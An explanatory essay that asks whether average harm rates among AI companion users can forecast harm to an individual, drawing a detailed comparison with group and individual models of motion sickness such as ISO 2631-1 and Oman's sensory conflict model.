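# Can average harm rates predict which users AI companions will harm?

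## What a harm rate says about one person

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Replika and Character.AI are companions, and so is ChatGPT when a user turns to it for comfort. Many users say the conversations help them. Some also come to feel they need the chatbot, or grow sad when they can't reach it, and researchers have begun to measure how common this is.

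A harm rate is the share of a defined group of users who show a defined harm over a defined period. Even if researchers knew that rate exactly, a user could conclude little from it about her own next six months unless she also knew how the harm is spread across the group. Motion sickness researchers have long worked on the same problem of using group data to predict what will happen to one person. The exposure they study is easier to measure, and their models provide a detailed comparison.

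### Who uses AI companions

Estimates of how many people use companions differ widely, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to the Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports shares of 7% and 20% for adults under 30, and 1% and 2% for those 65 and over.

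Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions*, from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), put the figure at 27% of adult internet users in the US. The center counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of these people had used AI to entertain themselves, while only 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship, so the gap between the two surveys probably comes more from how they define companionship than from differences in behaviour.

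Younger people's answers vary even more. Gallup found that 33% of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. But only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England said they used chatbots for mental health support, according to *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support within a year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose chatbots accounted for most of this use.

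Even on a single platform, the share of people who count as companion users depends on how it is measured. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words. Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship.

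A harm rate depends on the number of users, which is its denominator. If one US adult in 1,000 became dependent on a companion, the harm rate among users would be 2.5% if 4% of adults were users, but under 0.4% if 27% were, even though the same people would be harmed.

### Dependence and distress

Emotional dependence here means a felt need for the chatbot, which researchers measure by questionnaire. Some sources define it more narrowly, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reserves the term for intense need and craving, together with an unhealthy pattern of submission and habits of thought such as self-deception.

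A related concept is problematic AI use, which *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines as engagement that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. The concept comes from research on gaming and smartphone addiction, and it deliberately excludes heavy use that stays purposeful and under control. Suh and colleagues asked people to rate ten statements from 1 to 5, then averaged the ratings to give each person a score. To turn these scores into a harm rate, someone must choose a cutoff, and a lower cutoff produces a higher rate from the same answers.

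Separation distress is sadness at losing access to the chatbot or at ending conversations with it. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked respondents to imagine losing the ability to talk to AI about personal matters. 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Missing something is weak evidence of harm, since people also miss things that are good for them.

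Broader distress, such as anxiety or low mood, is harder to attribute to a companion because it can also be the reason someone uses one. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress turn to these tools for help, compared with nearly a third of adult users overall. Companion users could therefore have a high rate of distress even if no companion caused it.

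Benefits can be counted in the same way. In the Elon survey, 77% of respondents said they often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, and 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse. One person may have given both answers. Any limits on using the 16% to predict one person's experience apply equally to the 77%.

### Two groups with the same monthly rate

Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 companion users each have a harm rate of 10% a month. In the shared-risk group, every user has a 10% risk of harm each month, regardless of what happened to them before. In the concentrated-risk group, the same 100 people are harmed every month and the other 900 never are.

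In any single month, about 100 people in each group are harmed. Each member of the shared-risk group has a 0.9 chance of getting through one month unharmed, so the chance of getting through six months is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. About 47% of that group are therefore harmed at least once in that time, while the figure for the concentrated-risk group is still 10%.

| Months with harm, out of six | Shared-risk group (expected number of people) | Concentrated-risk group (number of people) |
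|---|---|---|
| None | 531 | 900 |
| One | 354 | 0 |
| Two | 98 | 0 |
| Three to five | 16 | 0 |
| Six | 0 | 100 |

Both groups suffer the same total harm, 600 person-months. In one group, nearly half the users have an occasional bad month, while in the other, a tenth of the users have six bad months in a row.

Real groups probably fall between these extremes. If 200 of the 1,000 users had a 40% monthly risk and the other 800 had a 2.5% risk, the monthly rate would again be 10%, and about 30% would have come to harm after six months. If each user's risk stays fixed, a 10% monthly rate alone shows only that between 10% and 47% of users will have come to harm after six months.

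The gap grows when the harm is rare and the period is short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That figure is consistent with two extremes, neither of them plausible. If the same people showed these signs every week, 0.15% of steady users would be affected over a year. If every user had an independent 0.15% risk each week, about 7.5% would be affected, fifty times as many.

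A researcher has to follow the same people to tell the groups apart, because a monthly poll of new respondents would show a 10% harm rate in both. One follow-up interview with the users harmed last month would be enough. About one in ten of them would report harm again in the shared-risk group, and all of them would in the concentrated-risk group.

For a user who knows only that she belongs to one of these groups, 10% is the right forecast for the first month, whichever group it is. By the second month, it is right only in the shared-risk group. In the other group, her risk is either 0 or 100%, and she can tell which by whether she was harmed in the first month.

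### Calibration and discrimination

Statisticians judge these forecasts by two separate standards, calibration and discrimination (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates, so about 10% of people given a 10% risk should come to harm. Discrimination is how well a forecast assigns higher risks to people who will come to harm than to people who will not.

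The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Across all pairs of a person who came to harm and a person who did not, it is the share in which the forecast gave the harmed person the higher risk, with ties counting as half. It equals 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for none.

Suppose every member of both groups gets the same forecast, a 10% chance of harm in the coming month. The forecast implies 100 harmed people per group, and about 100 are harmed, so it is calibrated on average. But it can't distinguish the people who will be harmed from those who won't. Each group contains about 90,000 pairs of one harmed and one unharmed person, and both people in every pair have the same forecast, so the AUROC is 0.5.

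How serious an AUROC of 0.5 is depends on the group. In the shared-risk group, no forecaster could do better, because nothing about the members distinguishes those who will be harmed next month from the rest. In the concentrated-risk group, a forecaster with the right list of 100 names would reach an AUROC of 1. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the harm is random or the forecaster lacks information.

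Good discrimination does not guarantee calibration either. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but women at extreme risk would appear to be safe.

A forecast needs discrimination to be useful for choosing whom to help. Doctors often choose more extensive surgery when ADNEX estimates a cancer risk of 10% or more, accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a cancer patient needed. A company or clinic could likewise set a threshold for warning companion users. But a single group rate assigns every user the same risk, so the company or clinic would have to warn all 1,000 users or none.

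There is still little evidence on how companion users might differ in their risk of harm. Suh and colleagues followed 114 adults for a year and checked nine personal characteristics, including loneliness, impulsivity, mental-health status and earlier AI use. Only age was reliably associated with later problematic use. However, the reasons people had given a year earlier for using AI, such as escape from stress or a wish for company, did predict it. This result is promising, but the sample was small, and the association would have to hold for people outside it before it could be used to forecast problematic use.

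### Modelling one person

Another way to get from the group to the individual is to model how one person changes over time. In an accumulation model, for example, the person's condition builds up with exposure and fades without it.

Such a model describes a person using states and parameters. A state changes from hour to hour or week to week, such as how nauseous a passenger feels or how strongly a user feels the need for the chatbot. A parameter is a number that stays fixed, or nearly so, and describes how the person reacts, such as how far an hour of exposure raises the state or how slowly the state falls afterwards. Two users with the same state today can have different parameters, and their states would then differ after a week without the chatbot.

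Researchers can't measure a person's parameters directly, so they fit them by recording exposure and symptoms for a while and then adjusting the parameters until the model's output matches the record as closely as possible. A close fit doesn't guarantee that the model will predict later harm. For example, someone could label the 100 people harmed in January in the shared-risk group as the susceptible ones. That list would match January perfectly, but it would include only about 10 of the 100 people harmed in February, no more than 100 names picked at random. In the concentrated-risk group, a list made the same way would include all 100.

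The February check is an out-of-sample forecast, a prediction of data that weren't used to fit the model. Companion research needs two kinds of out-of-sample test. A model of one user could be fitted to the first four weeks of her record and tested on the fifth. A model meant to work on strangers has to be tested on new people, preferably from another time or place. For example, ADNEX was built on data from 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019, where its AUROC was 0.91.

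Motion sickness illustrates such tests well. Instruments can measure exposure as the strength and duration of a ship's or car's motion. People react very differently to the same motion, so one passenger may vomit on a crossing while another feels well. Researchers have built group formulas, which predict how many people will fall ill, and accumulation models with a few parameters per person.

Exposure to a companion is harder to put into one number. Kirk and colleagues did so in an experiment by building five versions of one chatbot, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and assigning each participant to one of them. Outside the laboratory, the obvious measure is time or frequency of use, but in Suh and colleagues' data, use for emotional purposes accounted for more of the link between motives and later problems than frequency did.

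An AI companion also adapts to its user, whereas a passenger has no influence on the waves. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a chatbot with memory is a meaningfully different partner at the 500th interaction than at the 10th, partly because of what the user has told it.

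## Predicting motion sickness for a group

Serious research on seasickness grew out of the Second World War, when troops arrived from sea crossings too ill to perform well (Bos, Diels and Souman, *Beyond Seasickness*, 2022). Researchers mostly wanted to know how many people a given motion would make ill. Their usual measure is motion sickness incidence (MSI), the percentage of a group that vomits during exposure to the motion.

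The most widely accepted formula for MSI comes from ISO 2631-1, an international standard on how vibration affects the whole body. Its current edition is ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997).

### From acceleration to a percentage

The formula starts with a record of vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared (m/s²). It first weights the acceleration by its frequency, in cycles per second (Hz), because a slow heave sickens people more than fast shaking of the same strength. The weight is highest near 0.17 Hz, or one cycle every six seconds. The standard's guidance on motion sickness covers only 0.1 to 0.5 Hz.

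The next steps are to square the weighted acceleration at each moment, add up the squares over the whole exposure and take the square root. The result is the motion sickness dose value (MSDV):

MSDV = √( ∫ a_w(t)² dt ), from t = 0 to t = T

Here a_w is the weighted acceleration and T is the length of the exposure in seconds. Multiplying by a constant then gives the percentage:

MSI = K_m × MSDV

K_m is 1/3 for a mixed group of men and women who are not used to the motion.

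When the motion stays equally strong throughout, the MSDV is the weighted acceleration times the square root of the time, as Diels, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain in *Motion sickness in automated vehicles*. Suppose a ferry's weighted acceleration averages 0.5 m/s² over a two-hour crossing. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, the square root of which is about 85, so the MSDV is about 42 and the MSI about 14%.

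| Weighted acceleration (m/s²) | Duration | MSDV | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 21 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 42 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 4 hours | 60 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 30 minutes | 42 | 14% |
| 1.0 | 2 hours | 85 | 28% |

Doubling the acceleration doubles the predicted sickness, but doubling the time raises it by only about 40%. Half an hour at 1.0 m/s² therefore gives the same prediction as two hours at 0.5 m/s². An earlier standard, from ISO (1985), used the same trade-off between acceleration and time.

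An MSI of 14% means about 14 of every 100 such passengers will vomit, but the formula doesn't identify which ones. Every passenger on the ferry gets the same forecast, so its AUROC is 0.5, like that of the single rate for companion users. An analyst can choose a different K_m for women, who vomit more often at sea than men do, but this only replaces one group rate with two.

### The experiments and ship surveys

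Much of the laboratory evidence comes from experiments in a cabin that a hydraulic piston drove up and down a tower in California. O'Hanlon and McCauley (1973), in *Motion sickness incidence as a function of the frequency and acceleration*, put more than 280 male college students in the cabin, two at a time and with no view out. Each student experienced one of 14 combinations of frequency and acceleration for two hours or until he vomited.

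Vomiting increased with acceleration at every frequency, and it was most common at 0.167 Hz. O'Hanlon and McCauley described the results with an S-shaped curve:

MSI = 100 × Φ( (log₁₀ a − μ) / 0.40 )

μ = 0.659 + 3.840 log₁₀ f + 2.467 (log₁₀ f)²

In these equations, a is the average acceleration in units of g (the acceleration of gravity), f is the frequency in Hz, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The value of μ sets the acceleration at which half the group vomits. The curve's typical error was about 4 percentage points on the data used to fit it.

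O'Hanlon and McCauley suggested that the curve has this shape because people's vomiting thresholds differ. If so, the group data contain some information about individuals. At 0.167 Hz, the equations put the middle threshold at about 0.15 g. The most susceptible sixth of the men would vomit at 0.06 g or less, while the most resistant sixth would need at least 0.37 g.

But each man took part only once, so the experiment couldn't show whether a man who vomited had a low threshold or was more susceptible than usual that day. Finding out would have required putting the same men back in the cabin. The same problem arises in telling the concentrated-risk group from the shared-risk group.

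The first version of the curve also had no term for length of exposure. McCauley, Royal and colleagues added one in *Motion sickness incidence* (1976).

*The motion of a ship at sea and the consequent motion sickness* (Lawther and Griffin, 1986) compared passengers' symptoms on real voyages with recordings of the ship's motion. The share of passengers who vomited reached nearly 40%. Vertical acceleration predicted sickness well, and adding the ship's other movements improved the prediction only slightly.

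*Motion sickness and motion characteristics of vessels at sea* (Lawther and Griffin, 1988) reports a larger survey of 20,029 passengers on 114 voyages aboard six ships, two hovercraft and a hydrofoil. The share of passengers who vomited rose linearly with vertical acceleration. Sickness also rose with time, and Lawther and Griffin proposed a motion "dose" that combined the motion's strength and duration. They had already calculated the frequency weighting from three sets of vomiting data, their own and those of two laboratory programmes, according to Joseph and Griffin (2008).

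The laboratory curve and the standard give similar estimates for the ferry. If all its motion were at 0.167 Hz, O'Hanlon and McCauley's equations would predict that about 10% of young men would vomit in two hours, compared with the standard's 14% for men and women together. The standard's figure would be expected to be higher because it includes women, who tend to be more susceptible.

### Recovery and the upper limit

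A linear formula can't be right for very large doses, because the predicted MSI passes 100% once the MSDV exceeds 300. ISO therefore restricts the formula to exposures that last between 20 minutes and about six hours and make no more than about 70% of people vomit.

The MSDV also never falls, even during calm stretches, because squared accelerations can't be negative. If the ferry has one rough hour at 0.5 m/s², four calm hours, and another rough hour, its MSDV is 42, the same as if the two rough hours had been consecutive.

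This is partly reasonable, because MSI counts everyone who has vomited, and that number can't go down either. But the MSDV can't be used to estimate how ill passengers feel after four calm hours. It also treats the last hour as a continuation of the first, although some passengers will have recovered by then and others may have become more sensitive.

Another family of models can represent both recovery and an upper limit. These models start from the leading explanation of motion sickness, a conflict between the motion a person senses and the motion the brain expects. In Jelte Bos and Willem Bles's 1998 version, the conflict is the difference between the sensed and expected vertical, in m/s².

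The model first passes this conflict, c, through a Hill function, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

h = (c/b)² / (1 + (c/b)²)

The constant b is the conflict that produces half the maximum effect. Bos and Bles set it at 0.5 m/s², so a conflict of 0.5 gives h = 0.5. A conflict of 1 gives 0.8 and a conflict of 2 gives 0.94, and each further doubling adds less.

The second step is a leaky integrator, which works like a bucket with a hole in it. The level rises while the conflict lasts and drains away afterwards. In its simplest form, the level M changes at this rate:

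dM/dt = (P × h − M) / τ

P is the highest percentage the model can reach, 85% in this version. The time constant τ, 12 minutes, sets how slowly the level rises and falls. Bos and Bles linked two such integrators in series, so that sickness starts slowly and then builds faster.

With a steady conflict of 0.5 m/s², this model's MSI is about 11% after 12 minutes and 41% after an hour. If the motion then stops, the MSI drops below 2% within another hour. MSI is meant to be the percentage of people who have vomited, which can't fall, so after the motion ends the output makes sense only as a rough level of sickness.

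The output is still a single figure for the whole group, because P, b and τ are the same for everyone. To describe one passenger, a researcher would have to fit these parameters to that passenger's symptoms.

Diels and colleagues acknowledge that conflict models can do more than the ISO formula. But they recommend starting from the formula when designing automated vehicles, because it needs fewer assumptions and researchers have tested the alternatives under only a few conditions.

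### Symptoms short of vomiting

Between 60% and 70% of car passengers feel carsick at some time, according to *Beyond Seasickness*, but few of them vomit. Car trips are shorter than sea crossings, and a driver can slow down or stop when someone complains. A count of people who vomit therefore misses much of the discomfort.

Researchers can measure milder symptoms with the Misery Scale (MISC), an 11-point rating from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). *Advancing ISO 2631-1 by considering pre-emesis symptoms in carsickness* (Bos, Souman and colleagues, 2024) reports MISC ratings from 96 people in motion simulators. Each session lasted 20 minutes or until the person reached a rating of 7. The simulators moved people up and down, forwards and backwards, or from side to side, always with a peak acceleration of 2 m/s² but at frequencies from 0.06 to 3.2 Hz.

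Symptoms were worst at about 0.23 Hz, slightly above the ISO standard's peak of 0.17 Hz. At higher frequencies they declined much less than the standard's weighting implies, which led Bos and colleagues to call the weighting a "gross underestimation" of the problem. Their evidence is good for comparing frequencies because the peak acceleration was always the same. It is weaker for estimating how many people in general would feel ill, because they recruited only people who had been motion sick before.

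The direction of motion matters too. Cars make people sick mostly by braking, accelerating and turning, but the ISO formula was developed for vertical motion. For side-to-side motion, Donohew and Griffin (2004), in *Motion sickness*, proposed a weighting that stays flat from about 0.03 to 0.25 Hz and then declines, whereas the ISO weighting peaks near 0.17 Hz.

The formula also has no term for what people can see or whether they can anticipate the next movement. Two passengers in the same car undergo the same motion, but one may be watching the road while the other reads.

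One way to extend the formula is to keep a dose and predict the whole range of symptoms from it. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has built such a model, which Souman, Bos and Bloothoofd (2025) describe in *Motion sickness predictions for floating wind turbine motion data*. It uses a revised MSDV that includes horizontal motion:

P(MISC > c) = Φ( β₁ + β₂ × MSDV )

This gives the share of people whose rating will exceed a level c. Setting c at 0 counts people with any symptom, 5 counts those with nausea, and 9 counts those who vomit. The S-shaped function Φ keeps the prediction below 100%.

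The two β values depend partly on susceptibility, measured by a questionnaire about past motion sickness, so researchers can make a forecast for people who are unusually prone to it. This is more specific than one rate for everybody, but people with the same questionnaire score still get the same forecast.

*What we don't (yet) know about self-driving carsickness* (Bos, Diels and Souman, 2022) questions whether a single gain such as K_m is enough to describe a person's susceptibility, because people might differ in how soon symptoms begin, how fast they build and how long they last.

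### The revision of the standard

ISO is revising the standard. It released a draft, *Mechanical vibration and shock* (2026), for comment in March 2026, and voting closed on 6 June, according to ISO's project record. ISO still lists the new version as under development, so the 1997 edition, with its 2010 amendment, remains in force.

The draft keeps motion sickness in the vibration standard, as guidance and not as a requirement, although Bos, Diels and Souman had argued for a separate standard on motion sickness in all its forms. It again covers only 0.1 to 0.5 Hz, but Bos and colleagues found symptoms well above that range.

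### What group predictions are good for

A designer choosing between two ships can use a group formula to predict which will make more people ill, without identifying those people. O'Hanlon and McCauley had this use in mind when they advised designers to avoid even moderate motion near 0.2 Hz, and warned that smoothing out faster vibration could make passengers sicker if it added slow motion.

Bos and colleagues suggest similar uses for cars. Software in an automated vehicle could brake and turn in ways that reduce motion at the most sickening frequencies, or offer passengers a longer route with fewer bends.

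Chinese researchers are working on a standard carsickness test for electric vehicles, according to *新能源汽车“晕车”“伤眼”隐患将纳入标准化测评* (央广网, 2026), a report on China National Radio's website. They recruit people who get carsick easily, record their symptoms and heart rates, and combine these with measurements from a test robot into a comfort score for the vehicle. Choosing susceptible people makes differences between vehicles easier to detect, but their rate of sickness would overstate the rate among ordinary passengers.

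Group models can inform a design before anyone has been exposed to it. Souman and colleagues used simulated motion to compare two floating bases for wind turbines, where maintenance engineers would work high above the sea. For a three-hour stay, the TNO model predicted that about half the engineers would have some symptom, about 5% would feel nauseous and almost none would vomit. The ISO formula predicted slightly more vomiting, up to about 5%. Both models gave a higher motion dose for the semisubmersible base, which floats partly under water, than for the tension-leg platform, which is anchored to the seabed with taut cables.

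The percentages are uncertain because no one had measured motion sickness in floating turbines, and the TNO model was fitted to exposures of about half an hour or less in which no one was allowed to get as far as vomiting. The ranking of the two bases is more dependable, because an error that raised or lowered both predictions equally would leave it unchanged. That ranking could help a company choose a base, but an engineer deciding whether to take the job would still need to know how she herself reacts to the motion.

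## How an individual accumulation model works

To forecast how one engineer will feel on the turbine, a model has to turn the motion into a minute-by-minute rating for her alone. Researchers split this problem into conflict generation, which is how strongly the motion provokes her at each moment, and conflict accumulation, which is how the effects build up and wear off.

### Sensory conflict

Sensory conflict is the mismatch between the motion a person senses and the motion her brain expects. According to the theory, the brain uses past experience and the commands it has just sent to the muscles to predict the signals from the eyes, inner ears and limbs. The prediction is nearly right when she walks across a room, but repeatedly wrong when she is a passenger in a car that keeps braking and swerving. After enough of these errors, she feels ill.

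The strength of the motion can't explain motion sickness by itself. Oman points out in *Sensory Conflict in Motion Sickness* that drivers and pilots can anticipate the motion, so they usually stay well while their passengers get sick. People can also get sick while sitting still in front of a wide cinema screen or walking around in new glasses. People whose inner-ear balance organs don't work seem to be immune.

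The evidence for conflict is indirect. When Charles Oman published the model in *Motion sickness* (1990), nobody had identified a neuron that signals conflict. According to a rival theory, unstable posture causes the sickness. Irmak, Pool and Happee, in *Objective and subjective responses to motion sickness* (2020), found that car passengers' heads rolled more as a drive went on, but not significantly more when they felt sicker. Their measurements were noisy, so this is only weak evidence against the rival theory. Conflict theory is more developed mathematically, and all the models below use it.

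### Oman's two paths

Oman wanted the model to reproduce the observation that someone who has felt sick for a while reacts almost instantly to each new provocation, although the same provocation had little effect at the start. The model's 1982 version failed to show how quickly nausea rises and falls once it is severe. The 1990 version solved this by processing the conflict along two paths.

The model first drops the sign of the conflict, because opposite errors cause the same nausea. The slow path then averages the conflict over roughly ten minutes, while the fast path responds within about a minute. The slow path's output also multiplies the fast path's input, so a person who has recently experienced conflict reacts more strongly to new conflict. Finally, the model adds the two outputs and raises the sum to a power.

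Each path consists of two leaky integrators in series, like those in Bos and Bles's model. Inoue, Liu and Wada (2024), in *A Digital Human Model for Symptom Progression of Vestibular Motion Sickness*, give a version that is equivalent to these equations:

Slow path: ds₁/dt = (c − s₁) / T₂ and ds/dt = (s₁ − s) / T₂

Fast path: df₁/dt = (K × s × c − f₁) / T₁ and df/dt = (f₁ − f) / T₁

Rating: MISC = (s + f)^p

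Here c is the size of the conflict, s is the output of the slow path and f is the output of the fast path. The first integrators in the slow and fast paths have levels s₁ and f₁. T₁ is the fast time constant, T₂ is the slow time constant, K is the gain and p is the power.

Oman's version also had a threshold below which no nausea appears, which this one leaves out. Oman used time constants of 600 seconds for the slow signal and 60 seconds for the fast one, and speculated that a hormone-like substance might carry the first and nerves the second. As Inoue and colleagues note, the original model was conceptual and didn't define the units of its output. Researchers had to fit it to people's reported nausea before they could use it to predict nausea ratings.

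### Where the rating settles

Suppose the conflict stays at a constant level A. The slow path's output rises until it equals A. The fast path's input is then K × A × A, and its output rises to that level as well. Adding the two outputs and applying the power gives the steady state:

MISC = (K × A² + A)^p

*Amplitude and Temporal Dynamics of Motion Sickness* (2022) gives useful estimates of K and p from an experiment at Delft University of Technology. Seventeen people wearing blackened goggles sat in a simulator that moved them forwards and backwards. Each person did four sessions, at least a week apart so that they wouldn't get used to the motion. The peak acceleration differed between sessions, from 1 to 2.5 m/s², and participants rated their symptoms every 30 seconds. The participants could see nothing and moved along only one axis, so the researchers used acceleration as a proxy for conflict.

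On average, sickness rose roughly in proportion to acceleration. Oman's power of about 2 doesn't fit this pattern, because doubling the conflict would multiply the steady-state rating by almost 16. The researchers tried a range of powers, and 0.4 matched the ratings best. With that power, doubling the conflict multiplies the rating by about 1.7.

The median gain was 70.8. At a conflict of 1, the steady state is therefore (70.8 + 1)^0.4, or about 5.5. The table compares this with a hypothetical person whose gain is 10.

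| Gain K | Steady-state MISC at A = 1 | Steady-state MISC at A = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70.8 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

On the Misery Scale, 5 means severe symptoms without nausea, 6 means mild nausea and 9 means retching. In the stronger motion, the person with the higher gain would be close to vomiting, while the other would have no nausea. The gains differ by a factor of seven but the ratings only by a factor of about two, because raising numbers to a power below 1 shrinks the ratio between them.

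The 9.6 is an extrapolation, since the experimenters stopped each exposure when the rating reached 6. Real sickness doesn't always level off. Four of the 17 participants retched or vomited within 30 seconds of reaching 6. The equations can't reproduce such a jump, because under constant conflict the predicted rating always levels off. It can also level off above the top of the scale. With the median gain and A = 2.5, it levels off at 11.5.

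Researchers disagree about where in the model to apply the power. The Delft team got a closer match by applying it to the summed output than to the conflict at the start. Inoue and colleagues tested 11 people in an automated wheelchair and found the opposite, using a Hill function to reshape the conflict before it entered the two paths. Both arrangements can reach the same steady state, but the rating changes differently before it gets there.

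### Recovery and hypersensitivity

The time constants don't affect the steady state, only how long the rating takes to reach it and how the rating falls when the motion stops. The next table shows the model's output for a person with a gain of 70.8 and time constants of one and seven minutes, close to the experiment's medians of 66 and 502 seconds. She has 20 minutes of motion at A = 1, rests for ten minutes and then has the same motion again.

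| Minutes into each phase | First exposure | Rest | Second exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 4.9 | – | 5.1 |

Sickness starts slowly in the first exposure because the slow path has accumulated little for the fast path to amplify. When the motion stops, the conflict and the input to the fast path are both zero. The fast path drains within minutes, and the rating falls with it.

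The slow path takes longer to drain. After ten minutes of rest, it is still at about two thirds of its level when the motion stopped. This remainder adds less than one point to the rating, so the passenger feels almost well. But when the motion resumes, the remainder multiplies the new conflict, and she reaches a rating of 4 in under five minutes, compared with more than 12 the first time.

This faster rise on re-exposure is called hypersensitivity. Bos and Bles's model can't reproduce it because the model has no slow path that amplifies a fast one. In their model, a passenger whose sickness had subsided would start again almost from the beginning.

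The experiments clearly show hypersensitivity. After a ten-minute rest, participants in the 2022 simulator experiment reached a given rating in 61% less time on average than before. In an earlier experiment, Irmak and colleagues drove passengers through repeated slaloms, let them rest until their rating fell to 2, and then started again. Ratings typically rose about 2.6 times as fast on the second drive as on the first.

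Breaks in both experiments rarely lasted longer than ten minutes. Two of the slalom passengers said their nausea came back hours later. The model can't produce such a relapse, because both paths can only decay when there is no new conflict.

### Same gain, different time constants

Three hypothetical passengers take the same steady ride at A = 1. Anna and Ben both have a gain of 70.8, but Anna's time constants are 1 and 7 minutes, while Ben's are 2 and 14 minutes. Clara has the same time constants as Anna but a gain of 17.

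| Minutes of motion | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.2 |

Ben's rating follows the same curve as Anna's but takes twice as long to reach each point. After ten minutes he seems much less susceptible than she does, but after an hour the difference has nearly gone. He also recovers more slowly, so ten minutes after the hour's ride his rating would still be 1.6, compared with 0.8 for Anna.

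Ben and Clara are harder to tell apart at first. People give their MISC ratings in whole numbers, so both would report 1 after five minutes and 2 after ten. By the end of the hour, Ben would report 5 and Clara 3. A forecaster with only a short record can therefore confuse a low gain with a long time constant, even though the two imply different forecasts for a long journey.

Real people vary at least this much. In the 2022 experiment, the standard deviations of the fast and slow time constants were 79 and 838 seconds, each larger than its median. This supports Bos, Diels and Souman's doubt that one number is enough to describe a person's susceptibility.

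### From five parameters to two

In its fullest form, the accumulation model has five parameters per person: a gain and a time constant for each path, plus the power. Extra parameters let the model fit a person's ratings more closely, but sparse, whole-number ratings can't determine all five.

Kotian, Pool and Happee (2025), in *Personalizing motion sickness models*, demonstrated the problem by running the fitting procedure from 100 random starting points. With three or more free parameters, the runs reached over 15 different solutions. With one or two free parameters, they reached only two solutions, and 95 of the 100 runs reached the same one. If many different sets of parameters fit a passenger's record, we can't treat any of them as a description of that passenger.

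Kotian and colleagues therefore fitted two parameters for each person and took the rest from earlier work.

| Parameter | Treatment in the two-parameter version |
|---|---|
| Gain of the fast path, K₁ | Fitted to each person |
| Time constant of the fast path, T₁ | Fitted to each person |
| Gain of the slow path, K₂ | Five times K₁ |
| Time constant of the slow path, T₂ | Seven times T₁ |
| Power, p | 0.4 for everyone |

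The link between the gains comes from Oman's model, and the power comes from the 2022 experiment. The link between the time constants comes from the slalom drives, where Irmak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the two. Fixing their ratio at seven increased the fitting error by only 1%.

But the 2022 experiment didn't reproduce that link, finding a correlation of only 0.07. The researchers suggested that the earlier correlation might have been a coincidence, or that fitting several strengths of motion together had weakened it. They also thought the time constants could plausibly be independent, since the fast response might depend on nerves and the slow one on hormones.

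The medians in the 2022 experiment still had a ratio of 7.6. A ratio of seven to one may therefore describe the group reasonably well but its individual members poorly. If so, the two-parameter version builds a group average into each personal forecast. The resulting errors would be most serious after a break. A passenger who falls ill quickly might stay hypersensitive for a long time, but with a fixed ratio the model has to predict that she will lose that sensitivity quickly too.

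The choice of two parameters also involved judgement. Statisticians often compare models using a score that penalises each extra parameter. With the usual penalties, the version with the smallest error still scored best, so Kotian and colleagues chose a larger penalty, sized so that neither the version with five personal parameters nor the one with none would score best. Using only one parameter made the match clearly worse, as Kotian, Pool and Happee (2023) had found in *Modelling individual motion sickness accumulation in vehicles and driving simulators*.

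The 44 participants fell into three clusters based on the two fitted parameters. The most susceptible people had a high gain and a short time constant, and the least susceptible had a low gain and a long time constant. A middle cluster had a low gain and a short time constant. An "average passenger" with the average gain of 15.2 and the average time constant of 52 seconds would not resemble any of the participants.

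### Shared conflict, personal accumulation

Acceleration in one direction is not an adequate proxy for conflict on a real road, because the car brakes, turns and tilts, and the passenger may be watching the road or a screen. Kotian and colleagues therefore use a hybrid of two models.

The conflict-generation model takes in the car's movement along three axes, its rotation about three axes, and any rotation the passenger can see. From these it calculates a single number at each moment, the gap between the sensed and the expected vertical. This part of the hybrid is the same for everyone. Its output then goes into an accumulation model that uses the passenger's own gain and time constant. Inoue and colleagues divide their model the same way but fit three or four parameters per person.

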